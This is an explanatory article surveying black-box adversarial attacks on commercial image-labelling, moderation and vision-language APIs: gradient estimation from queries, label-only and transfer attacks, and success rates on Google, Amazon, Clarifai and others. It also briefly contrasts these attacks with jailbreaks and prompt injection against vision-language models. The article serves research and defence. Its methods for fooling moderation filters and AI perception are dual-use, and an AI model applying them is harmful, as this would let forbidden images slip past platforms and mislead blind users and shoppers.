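# Black-box adversarial attacks on commercial image-captioning and vision APIs: rate limits, query budgets and disclosure practice

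## What cloud vision services do and what an adversarial image is

A cloud vision service analyses images on its owner's computers for other companies that pay to use it. A customer's program sends an image over the internet through an API (application programming interface, a fixed format for requests between programs) and receives a description that a machine can act on. An adversarial image is one that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misinterprets it but a person notices nothing wrong. Researchers studying black-box attacks investigate whether an outsider can make such images for a commercial service without seeing the model behind it.

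### What the services sell

Google's Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition and Microsoft's Azure Vision share many features, and the most basic is labelling images. The *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* define a label as an object, scene or concept found in an image. Each label has a confidence score between 0 and 100, so a photograph of a beach might come back with 99 for "Water" and 35 for "Palm Tree". Amazon describes the score as the probability that the label is correct, but labels that score 90 are not necessarily right 90% of the time.

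Object detection also gives the position of each thing the model finds, usually as a rectangle around it, and text reading turns the writing on signs or documents into characters. Moderation services assess whether a picture is fit to publish. Google Cloud's *Features list* describes one that rates an image for adult, spoof, medical, violent and racy content on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Amazon's equivalent returns a tree of labels, from broad categories such as explicit nudity down to narrower ones, and lets the customer choose the score at which to act. Someone who wants a forbidden picture to pass therefore only needs to get its score just under the customer's threshold, and doesn't have to make the model mistake it for any particular thing.

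Captions, whole sentences that describe a picture, are the product that has changed most. Of these three services, only Azure Vision offers them; neither Google's feature list nor AWS's *What is Amazon Rekognition?* includes captioning. Microsoft says Azure Vision can write one sentence for the whole image or a separate one for each object in it. In August 2026 Microsoft still advertised automatic captions on its *Azure Vision in Foundry Tools* product page, but it will retire the Image Analysis API, which provides them, on 25 September 2028. It will support existing customers until then, and for most image analysis it directs them to OpenAI's GPT models or to Content Understanding, a managed service that also relies on generative AI.

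Google has already replaced its separate model for captions and questions about pictures with Gemini, its general model. Google Cloud's *Migrate to Imagen 3* gives 24 June 2025 as the date from which both features were deprecated, and directs their users to Gemini. In March 2026 Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* listed the old model among discontinued endpoints and advised customers to switch before 30 June. Google and Amazon still offer their older labelling services, Cloud Vision and Rekognition, although AWS closed two Rekognition features, streaming video and bulk image analysis, to new customers from 30 April 2026, according to its *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*.

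GPT and Gemini are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Their answers are harder to mark right or wrong than a list of labels. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Image understanding* prompts two versions of Gemini to say what a picture of scones shows. One sample answer begins with blueberry scones on parchment paper, the other with an overhead shot of a "rustic, artistic arrangement". Both may be correct. Researchers studying attacks on captions therefore have to decide what counts as a wrong description before they can report a success rate, while those studying attacks on labels can often just check whether the label changed.

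### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found an almost identical-looking version that the network misclassified. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with a photograph of a panda, x, and an altered copy, x̃. The network identifies the panda in x but misclassifies x̃, even though the distance between them, ‖x − x̃‖, is so small that they look the same to people.

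An attacker usually sets a perturbation budget in advance, which is the largest change to the image that the attack may make. A digital colour image normally stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, and each number runs from 0 (darkest) to 255 (brightest). A budget of 8/255 means that each number may change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, while a value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0. The limit applies to each number separately, so an attack may change all of them at once. Amazon says its service works best with images of at least 640 by 480 pixels, and an image of that size contains 921,600 of these numbers.

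Perturbation budgets can be measured in other ways. Szegedy and colleagues measured the overall distance between the original and altered images, which allows a few pixel values to change a lot if the rest stay the same. Figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same measure.

Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong answer counts as success, or targeted, where the model must give a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Targeted attacks are generally harder because most wrong answers don't count. For example, Szegedy and colleagues carried out a targeted attack by altering a varied set of photographs so that one network classified all of them as an ostrich.

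*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why a change too small to see can affect a model's output, using a simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker moves every value by a small amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Every shift then increases the total. With n values and weights of average size m, the total rises by ε × m × n, which can be large even when ε is tiny because an image has so many pixel values.

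Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large, the total typically moves by about ε × m × √n. For the 640-by-480 image, √n is 960, so the coordinated change has 960 times the effect of a typical random one, although both are equally faint to the eye.

Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same reasoning to apply, and supported this by showing that a quick method built on the assumption fooled a wide variety of models. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) mentions another possible explanation, that models may rely on image features that do not match human perception. Both explanations could be true, and neither suggests that the flaw is limited to one badly built model.

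### Gradients and black-box access

The coordinated change depends on knowing which way to push each pixel value. In a neural network, this comes from the gradient, a list of numbers showing how quickly the model's error would grow or shrink if each pixel value rose slightly. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early attack that uses the sign of each number to decide whether to brighten or darken that value, then shifts all the values together. A computer can calculate the whole gradient in one pass back through the network, provided it has the network's weights.

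NIST calls access white-box when an attacker has the model's weights, architecture and training data. NIST studies white-box attacks mainly because they test a system against the worst case. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST cites the prediction services of public cloud providers as an example. Gray-box access falls between the two, as when an attacker knows a model's architecture but lacks its weights.

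A black-box attacker's main problem is the missing gradient. The attacker can still change one value in the picture, send it to the service, and see whether the score changes. Each picture sent, with its answer, is one query. Testing every value in the 640-by-480 image this way would take 921,600 queries and reveal roughly what a white-box attacker learns in a single pass. The result would hold only near that picture, so the attacker would have to measure again after each substantial change. Some services return only a final label, with no usable score. Most published black-box attacks are ways to avoid making so many queries. NIST divides them into attacks that estimate a useful direction from far fewer answers, and attacks that someone prepares on a different model they can inspect, in the hope that the service will make the same mistake.

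### How adversarial images differ from noise

Models also fail on images degraded by random noise. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, added impulse noise to photographs and submitted them to the demonstration website of Google's service. Impulse noise sets randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255, which looks like a scatter of bright and dark specks. The researchers raised the share of affected values until none of the returned labels were related to the original ones. Across 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, this took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was always enough. Hiding a face from the service's face detector took 23.8% on average across 40 portraits. The service labelled one photograph of an antelope "Mammal" at 92% and "Gazelle" at 91%, but with 10% noise its top label was "Ecosystem".

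The paper calls these noisy pictures "a form of adversarial examples", and they meet its own definition, which requires only that a person still recognise the content. They fail the stricter test that a person should notice nothing wrong, because the specks are plainly visible. At 14.25% noise, about 131,000 of the 921,600 values in a 640-by-480 image, chosen purely at random, would change to 0 or 255. A value of 120 would therefore change by 120 or 135, while a budget of 8/255 allows a change of at most 8.

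Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with crafted changes on images of handwritten digits. When the noise was so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Crafted changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

So the 2017 experiment is good evidence that a commercial service could be brittle, but weak evidence about crafted attacks on it. It also covers Google's service on only one day, 7 April 2017. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) found that the service had since become more robust to altered inputs, though rotating a picture could still change its labels. Hosseini and colleagues proposed a noise filter as a remedy, and when they applied it to the noisy pictures, Google's service returned mostly the original answers. But they tested the filter only on random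 noise, and an attacker who knows about it can take it into account.

### How they differ from jailbreaks and hidden instructions

Vision-language models make another confusion possible because they follow instructions and have rules about what they will do. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break the rules its makers trained into it. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model handles, such as words in a picture, which the model then follows as if it came from the user. In that case the model reads the picture correctly but wrongly acts on the words in it.

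An adversarial image interferes earlier, with what the model perceives. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, stress that a model under this kind of attack still answers honestly and within its policy, but about the wrong picture. A moderation model that approves a pornographic picture because it perceives a harmless scene has applied its rules faithfully. Training the model to refuse bad requests doesn't help, because it perceives nothing to refuse. What separates these attacks from jailbreaks is their effect, not their technique. Other researchers have computed faint pixel changes meant to make a model violate its policy, and those count as jailbreaks however similar the images look.

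Zhang and colleagues illustrate the limits of controlling perception by imagining an attacker who can make a model see anything. If the model has access to current news, even this attacker could not get it to answer "who died today?" with the name of a living billionaire, because no image would make that an honest answer. An attacker who also chooses the question can still mislead readers. Suppose readers see a headline announcing that a famous billionaire has died, while the model sees a portrait of a particular billionaire. Asked "who is it?", the model truthfully names the person in the portrait, and readers wrongly conclude that this person has died.

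### Who could be harmed

People who cannot see a picture depend most on its description. Microsoft's *Overview* of its captioning feature presents it as a way to write alt text, the image descriptions on web pages that screen readers pass on to their users. Google Cloud's *Visual question and answering (VQA)* listed accessibility for visually impaired users among the purposes of its older model. A blind reader has no easy way to check a description against the image. Zhang and colleagues observe that sighted users assume the model sees what they see, so they often have no reason to check. In one of the paper's examples, from tests on production models, a user asks whether a medicine is safe during pregnancy and gets an answer about a different picture.

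Platforms that use automated moderation face a different risk. The attacker wants the software to miss a forbidden picture that human viewers will still recognise. This harms the viewers as well as the platform. CoStar, a property-information company, receives more than 150,000 images a day and has AWS's moderation service analyse all of them. People can look at only a fraction of that many images, and AWS warns that the service does not catch all offensive content.

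Adversarial images can affect shoppers because software increasingly looks at products for them. Zhang and colleagues consider an assistant that compares product photographs and recommends or buys one of the items. Sellers normally supply their own photographs, so a dishonest seller would have the motive and the means to alter one. The seller would also have good reason to prefer a change too faint to see, since the photograph would have to look routine if an auditor examined it later.

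## Attacks that learn from the service's answers

Every answer from a labelling service contains some information about the model's gradient, which the attacker cannot see. Suppose a service labels a photograph "Dog" with a score of 92, then gives a slightly altered copy the same label with a score of 90. The alteration lowered the score, so the attacker keeps it and tries another. Query-based attacks repeat this until the label changes. The number of queries needed depends largely on how much information each answer contains.

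### What the attacker gets to see

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, described three restrictions that attackers meet in practice. In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees a score for every class but can make only a limited number of queries. In the partial-information setting, the service returns scores for only its top few labels, as Google Cloud Vision does. In the label-only setting, the attacker gets a ranked list of labels without scores; the paper's example is Google Photos, which tagged people's pictures.

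A service may leave scores out simply because its customers don't need them. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, note that Google's labels come from a catalogue of tens of thousands, so an ordinary customer would hardly want a score for each. ("SoK" is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey paper in computer security.)

Suya and colleagues collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker needs. The most basic distinction is whether the attacker can send test images to the target. An attacker who can't, for example because only the victim can run the filter, has to prepare everything beforehand. In their classification, attackers who can send queries get one of three kinds of feedback: the top label alone, scores for the top k labels, or scores for every label. Suya and colleagues also consider how closely the attacker's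 own data resembles the target's training images and whether there is enough of it to train a useful model. The attacks described in this section need almost no such data, but it matters far more for attacks that use a second model as a stand-in for the target.

The two schemes define label-only access differently. Ilyas and colleagues allow a ranked list, so an attacker who wants the answer "dog" can see that label move up from fifth place to third. Under Suya and colleagues' definition, the attacker sees only the top label and learns nothing about "dog" until it comes first. Ilyas and colleagues also treat a limited number of queries as a separate setting, while Suya and colleagues treat it as a limit that can apply with any kind of feedback.

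### Estimating the gradient from scores

Measuring the gradient one colour value at a time is expensive even for an attacker who sees every score. A careful measurement takes two queries per value, one with the value slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, one gradient would take

2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries.

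Ilyas and colleagues avoided this cost with a technique called natural evolution strategies, which changes all the colour values at once. The attacker generates a random pattern u, with one random number for each colour value, and sends two pictures: one with a faint version of the pattern added, and one with the same faint pattern subtracted. After doing this for n patterns, the attacker estimates the gradient g of the score F at the picture x:

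g ≈ (1/n) × Σ uᵢ × [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ

Here σ is a small number that sets how faint the patterns are. The part after uᵢ is a slope that measures how quickly the score rises as the attacker adds pattern i. A pattern that raises the score gets a positive weight in the average, one that lowers it gets a negative weight, and one that makes no difference gets a weight near zero.

Every pattern mixes useful changes with harmful ones, so a single slope isn't enough to tell which parts of the pattern helped. But if brightening a colour value raises the score, that value will tend to be brighter in patterns with positive weights and darker in patterns with negative weights. Its contributions therefore add up over many patterns, while accidental contributions are positive as often as negative and mostly cancel.

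The attack saves queries by stopping long before the estimate is accurate. With far fewer patterns than colour values, most individual entries in the estimate are poor, but the estimate as a whole still points in a direction that raises the score. If the score behaves like a weighted sum near the picture, which is roughly what Goodfellow and colleagues argued about neural networks, then a small step along the estimate changes the score in proportion to the average of the squared slopes. That average can't be negative, so the step never lowers the score.

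Ilyas and colleagues also use the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard theorem about random projections. It implies that the number of patterns needed to bring the average of the squared slopes close to its true value depends on the accuracy wanted, not on the size of the image. The estimate also contains many useless changes, which use up part of the perturbation budget but have little effect on the score because they are random.

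Later experiments support the idea that a rough gradient is enough. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that an attacker needs the correct direction, up or down, only for the 20% to 30% of colour values that matter most. Getting just those directions right gave success rates above 70% on standard image collections.

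Ilyas and colleagues tested their method on a classifier that labelled 78% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 randomly chosen images, each aimed at a random wrong class. Each colour value could change by at most 5% of the range, or just under 13 steps out of 255. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries. A typical complete attack therefore took about one forty-sixth of the queries that the value-by-value method would have needed to estimate a single gradient.

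### When scores are missing

A targeted attack is harder when a service shows only its top labels. If the picture shows skiers and the attacker wants the answer "dog", that label probably won't appear in the list, so the attacker has no score to raise. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started with a photograph of a dog, which the model already labelled "dog", and changed it in stages to resemble the picture of the skiers. At each stage they used the score for "dog" to keep that label in the list. The final picture looks like the skiers, lies within the perturbation budget and still gets the label "dog".

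In the hardest form of this setting, the attacker sees only the top label and its score. The attack still succeeded on 93.6% of the 1,000 images, with a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as when the attacker sees all the scores.

Without any scores, the attacker has to construct a substitute. Ilyas and colleagues sent many copies of the current picture, each with a little random noise, and measured how often the model still returned the target label. The more often the noisy copies keep the label "dog", the farther the picture probably is from the edge of the region that the model calls "dog". The share of copies that keep the label rises and falls much as a score would, but measuring it once takes a whole batch of queries, and each gradient estimate takes many measurements. The researchers ran the attack on 100 images instead of 1,000. It succeeded on 90% of them, with a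 median of 2.7 million queries, about five times the 536,406 that the value-by-value method needs for one gradient.

Later label-only attacks are much cheaper because they measure distances instead. If an attacker adds a pattern to a picture more and more strongly, the label will usually change at some point. Liu and colleagues show why the strength at that point is informative. If the boundary between two labels is roughly flat near the picture, then

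r = R / cos θ,

where r is the distance to the boundary along the attacker's pattern, R is the shortest possible distance, and θ is the angle between the pattern and the gradient. A pattern that changes the label sooner is therefore closer to the gradient. The attacker can compare two patterns by finding where each one changes the label, and needs no score to do it.

Most deployed services return scores for only the top few labels (top-k scores), but of the 164 attacks Suya and colleagues surveyed, only the one by Ilyas and colleagues was explicitly designed for such scores. Suya and colleagues built a stronger one by adapting a method that normally uses all the scores. They then ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries each, showing the attacker only the top label and its score. Their new attack clearly beat the older one as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip, an attack that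 uses only the label, mostly did better than both. They were surprised that the known attacks did no better with partial scores than with labels alone, since partial scores include the label and give the attacker more information.

An extra score can't make an attack harder, because the attacker can ignore it. The result therefore reflects where researchers had put their effort more than how well partial scores protect a service. Suya and colleagues also report that, within 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks with access to every score almost always succeeded. An attack that made good use of partial scores should succeed at a rate between those two.

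### Skiers labelled "dog"

The research classifier in these experiments had a known list of 1,000 classes, but Ilyas and colleagues had no complete list of the labels Google Cloud Vision might return. The number of labels it returned also varied from picture to picture. Its scores were neither probabilities nor the raw values from which a network usually computes probabilities, so a change from 60 to 70 had no clear meaning.

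labsix made Google's service label a photograph of skiers as "dog", a label it had not returned for the original picture. The altered version received "Dog" at 91% and "Dog Like Mammal" at 87%. *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), labsix's short account of the work, calls this the first targeted attack, to the group's knowledge, on a commercial classifier that reveals only partial information. The group published both pictures so that readers could submit them to Google's demonstration page.

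This single example shows that such an attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed. The perturbation budget was 10% of the range, or about 25 steps out of 255, which was twice the budget in the experiments on the research classifier. The attack also changed only part of the description. Below the two dog labels, Google's service still returned "Snow" at 84%, "Arctic" at 70% and "Winter" at 67%. The attack would have fooled a program that read only the top label, but not one that checked for a winter scene.

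### Searching fewer directions

The next step was to reduce the number of directions an attack has to search. Any picture is a sum of waves, from broad ones that brighten or darken large areas to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. JPEG compression relies on the fact that the broad waves contain most of what people recognise in a photograph. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, reasoned that neural networks probably respond most to the broad waves too. An attacker who used only those waves would have far fewer directions to search and would find useful ones more often.

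They checked this by attacking a classifier to which they had full access. Each image contained 150,528 colour values. Restricting the attack to combinations of 2,352 broad waves cut the search to one sixty-fourth of its original size. The attack still succeeded on every image, although the average squared change was about 2.5 times as large. With only 147 waves, the success rate fell to 56%.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger then applied the restriction to a label-only method, the boundary attack. This starts from random noise that the model misclassifies and moves gradually towards the original picture, rejecting any step that brings back the correct label. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the broad-wave version needed a median of 1,128 queries, compared with 4,020 for the unrestricted version. An attack counted as successful once the typical change per colour value had fallen to about 8 steps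 out of 255. These were untargeted attacks, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 2.7 million queries in the label-only experiment of 2018. The same restriction reduced the median for the targeted, score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues from 22,389 queries to 12,444.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger again show one example image for Google Cloud Vision. The service's top label was "dog breed" for the original and "close-up" after about 1,000 queries, with a change to the image that the researchers call reasonably unobtrusive. The unrestricted boundary attack had not found a small enough change after 8,000 queries. The attack met their definition of success, which was a new top label that was missing from the original list. But "close-up" could accurately describe a photograph of a dog, so the attack changed the answer without necessarily making it wrong.

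In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) went back to using scores and dropped the gradient estimate. Their attack picks one direction at random, such as a single colour value or a single broad wave, and takes a small step along it. If the score for the correct label falls, the attack keeps the step. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that doesn't help, it tries another direction. Each update took only 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

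The method works because useful directions are common. Moving a single random colour value one way or the other lowered the correct label's score in 73% of cases. With broad waves, this rose to 98%. An attacker who can make progress in nearly any direction gains little by using queries to find the best one.

The directions are all at right angles to each other, so no step can undo an earlier one, and the total change after T steps of size ε has a length of at most ε × √T. Four hundred steps, for example, change the picture by at most 20 times the length of one step. An attacker can take larger steps to save queries or smaller ones to keep the change faint.

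In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the version that changes single colour values succeeded 98.6% of the time, with an average of 1,665 queries. The broad-wave version succeeded 97.8% of the time, with an average of 1,283. Under the same conditions, the score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues succeeded 85.4% of the time, with an average of 28,174. Query counts varied widely between pictures. The median for the broad-wave version was 582, and one picture took 36. Targeted attacks needed several times as many queries, with an average of 7,899 for the version that changes single colour values.

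Comparisons of query counts depend heavily on when the experimenters stop the attack. Guo and colleagues list the earlier broad-wave boundary attack at 30,000 queries per picture, yet the paper that introduced it reports an average of 2,926 for a change only slightly larger. A boundary attack starts with a misclassified picture and keeps making the change fainter for as long as it runs, so its query count means little unless the researchers also report how small the change had to be before they considered the attack finished.

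The 2019 study also reported a success rate on a live service, not just an example. Google Cloud Vision didn't return a score for every label, so Guo and colleagues tried to remove the original picture's top three labels by lowering whichever of them had the highest score. After 5,000 queries per image, this had worked on about 70% of 50 random images, compared with 25% for the broad-wave boundary attack. Because the sample was so small, the true rate for their attack could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 56% to 81%.

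This test also counted any changed answer as a success, even if the new answer was correct. In the paper's main example, the service had already scored an unaltered picture of camera equipment at 61% for "Gun" and 53% for "Weapon". The attack strengthened this confusion. For the altered picture, the service returned both labels at the top, each at 94%, which would be a serious mistake for a moderation system.

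All these tests on Google's service are several years old. They show how quickly the attacks improved, but they are weak evidence about the models Google runs today.

### Live services in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on attacks that use only the top label. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) justifies this by saying that cloud vision services often reveal only their final decision. That is true of some products, but Google's and Amazon's labelling services also return scores. A label-only attack on them ignores these scores, so its results may understate what an attacker could do.

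Liu and colleagues recently ran untargeted, label-only attacks on the live image-labelling services of Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga, a smaller company that specialises in image recognition. Their method moves every colour value up or down by the same amount, so the attacker only has to find a good pattern of increases and decreases. Earlier attacks of this type started with a uniform change to the whole picture. Liu and colleagues instead start with a pattern based on the picture's own mix of broad and fine waves, which takes no queries to construct. They then improve it by reversing the changes to whole groups of neighbouring values, following the shapes already in the pattern.

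The table compares one version of their attack with ADBA, the best earlier method in their tests. The perturbation budget was 5% of the range, as in the 2018 experiments on the research classifier. The query counts are averages over successful attacks only.

| Service | ADBA: success rate | ADBA: queries | New attack: success rate | New attack: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 105 | 100% | 20 |
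| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| Tencent | 33% | 26 | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 26 | 90% | 20 |

With twice the budget, the new attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on all four services, averaging 16 queries. In 2019, the best published attack on Google's service used 5,000 queries to succeed on about 70% of images.

Much of that improvement is real, because the new method also beat its rivals on research models under identical conditions. On a standard ImageNet classifier, with at most 50 queries per picture, it succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 22.5% for ADBA. But this comparison raises a question about the commercial results, because it would be odd if Google's service were so much easier to fool than an ordinary research model.

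The way the services label pictures may explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues define success as a top label that differs from the correct one. A research classifier has 1,000 separate classes, but a commercial service has thousands of overlapping labels, and several may be correct for the same picture. For the antelope photograph that Hosseini and colleagues submitted, Google's service scored "Mammal" and "Gazelle" only one point apart. A shift of two points would have changed the top label, even though both labels were correct. If some of the successes in 2026 were of this kind, a success rate of 100% would overstate how often the service was wrong.

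The changes may also be easier to see than the budget suggests. This attack shifts nearly all colour values by the same amount, in blocks, whereas most attacks leave some values almost untouched. The shift can be nearly 13 steps out of 255 at the smaller budget and about 25 at the larger one. Liu and colleagues say their pictures look about as good as those from other attacks of the same type, and slightly worse than those from some other methods.

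Models trained to resist adversarial images are much harder to attack. On one such ImageNet classifier, the same version of the new method succeeded only 48.5% of the time with up to 1,000 queries per image, compared with 45% for ADBA. A better search helps less when fewer directions of change to the image fool the model.

Targeted attacks also need fewer queries than they used to, but they still lag behind untargeted ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their starting pattern may be a poor guide towards a particular wrong label. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) presents a targeted label-only method that uses the edges in a picture to make faster progress early on. It outperformed earlier methods at budgets below 1,000 queries, compared with the 2.7 million that such attacks typically needed in 2018, though this doesn't mean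 that most attacks succeed within 1,000 queries. Research also continues on other query-based techniques. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) calls query-based attacks "especially dangerous" because they can reach systems that outsiders can access only through an API.

Vision-language models return text instead of labels and scores, but an attacker can get the missing feedback by asking them to compare images. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) showed models two versions of a picture and asked which was less likely to contain a given object, such as a dog. With up to 1,000 queries per picture and a perturbation budget of 32/255, the attack made GPT-5 mini answer that the correct object was absent in 35.1% of 57 images.

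Some of the highest success rates on live services don't depend mainly on queries. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports changing the top three categories returned by Baidu's object recognition service for 92% of 50 images, using a limited number of queries. But the attack started from changes computed on a different model that the researchers had full access to, and many of the images fooled Baidu's service before the queries had finished.

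## Attacks prepared on other models

In a transfer attack, the attacker alters a picture until it fools one or more other image classifiers, called surrogate models, and then sends the picture to the service. Many trained classifiers are free to download, and the attacker can compute their gradients without querying the service. The attack works if the service makes a similar mistake, in which case researchers say that the picture transfers. The attack may need only one query, so a cap on queries does little to stop it.

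### The test on Clarifai

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, first tested attacks on five research models, using 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. Untargeted attacks transferred easily. Each model mislabelled between 61% and 95% of the pictures prepared on another model. Targeted attacks rarely transferred, with a second model giving the chosen wrong label at most 4% of the time.

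The researchers guessed that a picture that fools several models at once would be more likely to fool another. They prepared targeted pictures on four of the models together and tested them on the fifth. The success rate rose to between 11% and 46%, depending on which model they left out.

They then sent 400 altered pictures to Clarifai, a company that sells image classification. They knew nothing about its model or training data, its labels differed from theirs, and they used none of its answers to prepare the pictures. Of the 100 targeted pictures made on four models, 18 received labels close to the chosen one, compared with 2 of the 100 made on a single model. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the photograph to many more of the targeted pictures, 76% of those made on four models and 57% of those made on one.

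The researchers judged by eye whether the returned labels were close enough to the target to count as a success, and they described this measure as subjective. For a picture of a viaduct with the target "window screen", Clarifai returned "window" and "wall". For a picture of rose hips with the target "stupa", a Buddhist shrine, it returned "Buddha" and "temple".

The alterations were also large. In the targeted images made on four models, the root-mean-square change per colour value was about 31 out of 255. Many later studies set a budget of 16/255, which keeps this figure at or below 16. The 18% therefore shows that a chosen meaning can carry over to an unknown commercial model, but not that a faint change is enough.

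### Why a picture fools more than one model

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that attacks transfer because different models learn similar functions, so a change aligned with one model's weights is also aligned with another's. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this by measuring the angles between the gradients of their larger models. The gradients were almost at right angles, which seems to imply that a change based on one model's gradient would not transfer to another.

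In an image, however, even a small departure from perpendicular matters a great deal. With 150,528 colour values, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a given gradient is typically about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. If the gradients of two models had a cosine of 0.05, they would look perpendicular, yet a small step along one would affect the other model about 19 times as much as a random step of the same length. This fits the finding that random noise transferred much worse than crafted changes. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (Juuti, Atli and Asokan, 2019) also cites later evidence that the cosine between two models' gradients reliably indicates whether pictures will transfer.

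For one photograph, Liu, Chen and colleagues plotted the boundary where each of the five models stopped giving the correct label, and the boundaries nearly coincided. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a more general measurement, in which the gap between two models' boundaries was on average smaller than the distance from a picture to either boundary. A change that moves a picture well past one model's boundary will therefore often move it past the other's, but a change that barely crosses the first may not. The smallest changes in the 2016 experiments transferred poorly.

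The same plots help explain why targeted attacks are harder. The researchers looked at a flat slice through the space of possible images, and no model assigned more than 21 of its 1,000 labels anywhere in it, so most target labels were absent. Farther from the original photograph, the models also assigned different wrong labels to the same image.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes the similarity between models' decision boundaries to their training data. Photographs contain patterns that help predict the label but that a slight change can disrupt, which the paper calls non-robust features. Models trained on separate samples of similar photographs tend to learn the same patterns, so disrupting those patterns tends to mislead all of the models. In the paper's experiments, the architectures that best learned one model's non-robust features were also the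 ones most often fooled by images made to attack that model.

This account may separate the brittle, non-robust patterns too neatly from the robust ones people use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) took a classifier for which only non-robust features were useful and tested it on pictures in which only robust features were useful. The classifier scored well above chance, but it should have scored at chance if the two kinds of feature were independent.

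Training practice also seems to help attacks transfer between models. Developers usually train vision models on randomly cropped and resized copies of each photograph, which teaches the models to recognise objects at different sizes. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S4ST*, compared versions of one network trained with the usual amount of resizing, with less, and with none. Attacks prepared on the versions with less resizing transferred less well, and those versions were also harder to fool. But the network trained without resizing labelled only 69.0% of standard test images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the normal version, so a vendor could hardly remove this cause of transfer without making its product less accurate.

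These explanations are compatible, but they are poor predictors of which attack will work. An attack can easily exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. Many methods therefore shift or resize the picture at random while computing the change, so that the change can't depend on exact details. Liu, Peng and colleagues examined three common rules of thumb for choosing such methods, including how much the surrogate's attention moves around the picture. Each often helped with adjusting a single method, but correlated at most weakly with success across different methods.

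### When is a label wrong?

In laboratory work, the surrogate and the target usually each give one label from the same list. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the standard measure, the fooling rate, as Q/P, where P is the number of altered pictures that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the target.

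Commercial services return several overlapping labels from a list that outsiders don't fully know, so this measure doesn't apply directly. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a baseball that Amazon Rekognition labelled "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. Scoring only the top label would count that as a mistake. For a picture of the digit zero, Rekognition returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", which are all correct but don't include the expected answer.

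Mao and colleagues handled this in two steps. For each class in their experiment, they looked through a service's answers to unaltered photographs and chose by hand the labels that they would accept as correct. They then ignored any label with a low confidence score. The cut-off was 50% for Amazon and Google but 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which attach low scores to many of their labels. In symbols, an answer P matches a class c if

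there is a pair (l, s) in P with s > σ and l in M_c,

where l is a label, s its score, σ the cut-off and M_c the list of accepted labels for c. An attack counts as a misclassification if the answer no longer matches the correct class. It counts as a match if the answer contains the wrong class that the surrogate saw.

The results depend on how generous the lists of acceptable answers are. If a list is too short, acceptable answers count as mistakes and the attack seems stronger than it is. A list that is too long undercounts misclassifications and overcounts matches. Mao and colleagues accepted "sports" for a baseball, so some of their lists are somewhat generous.

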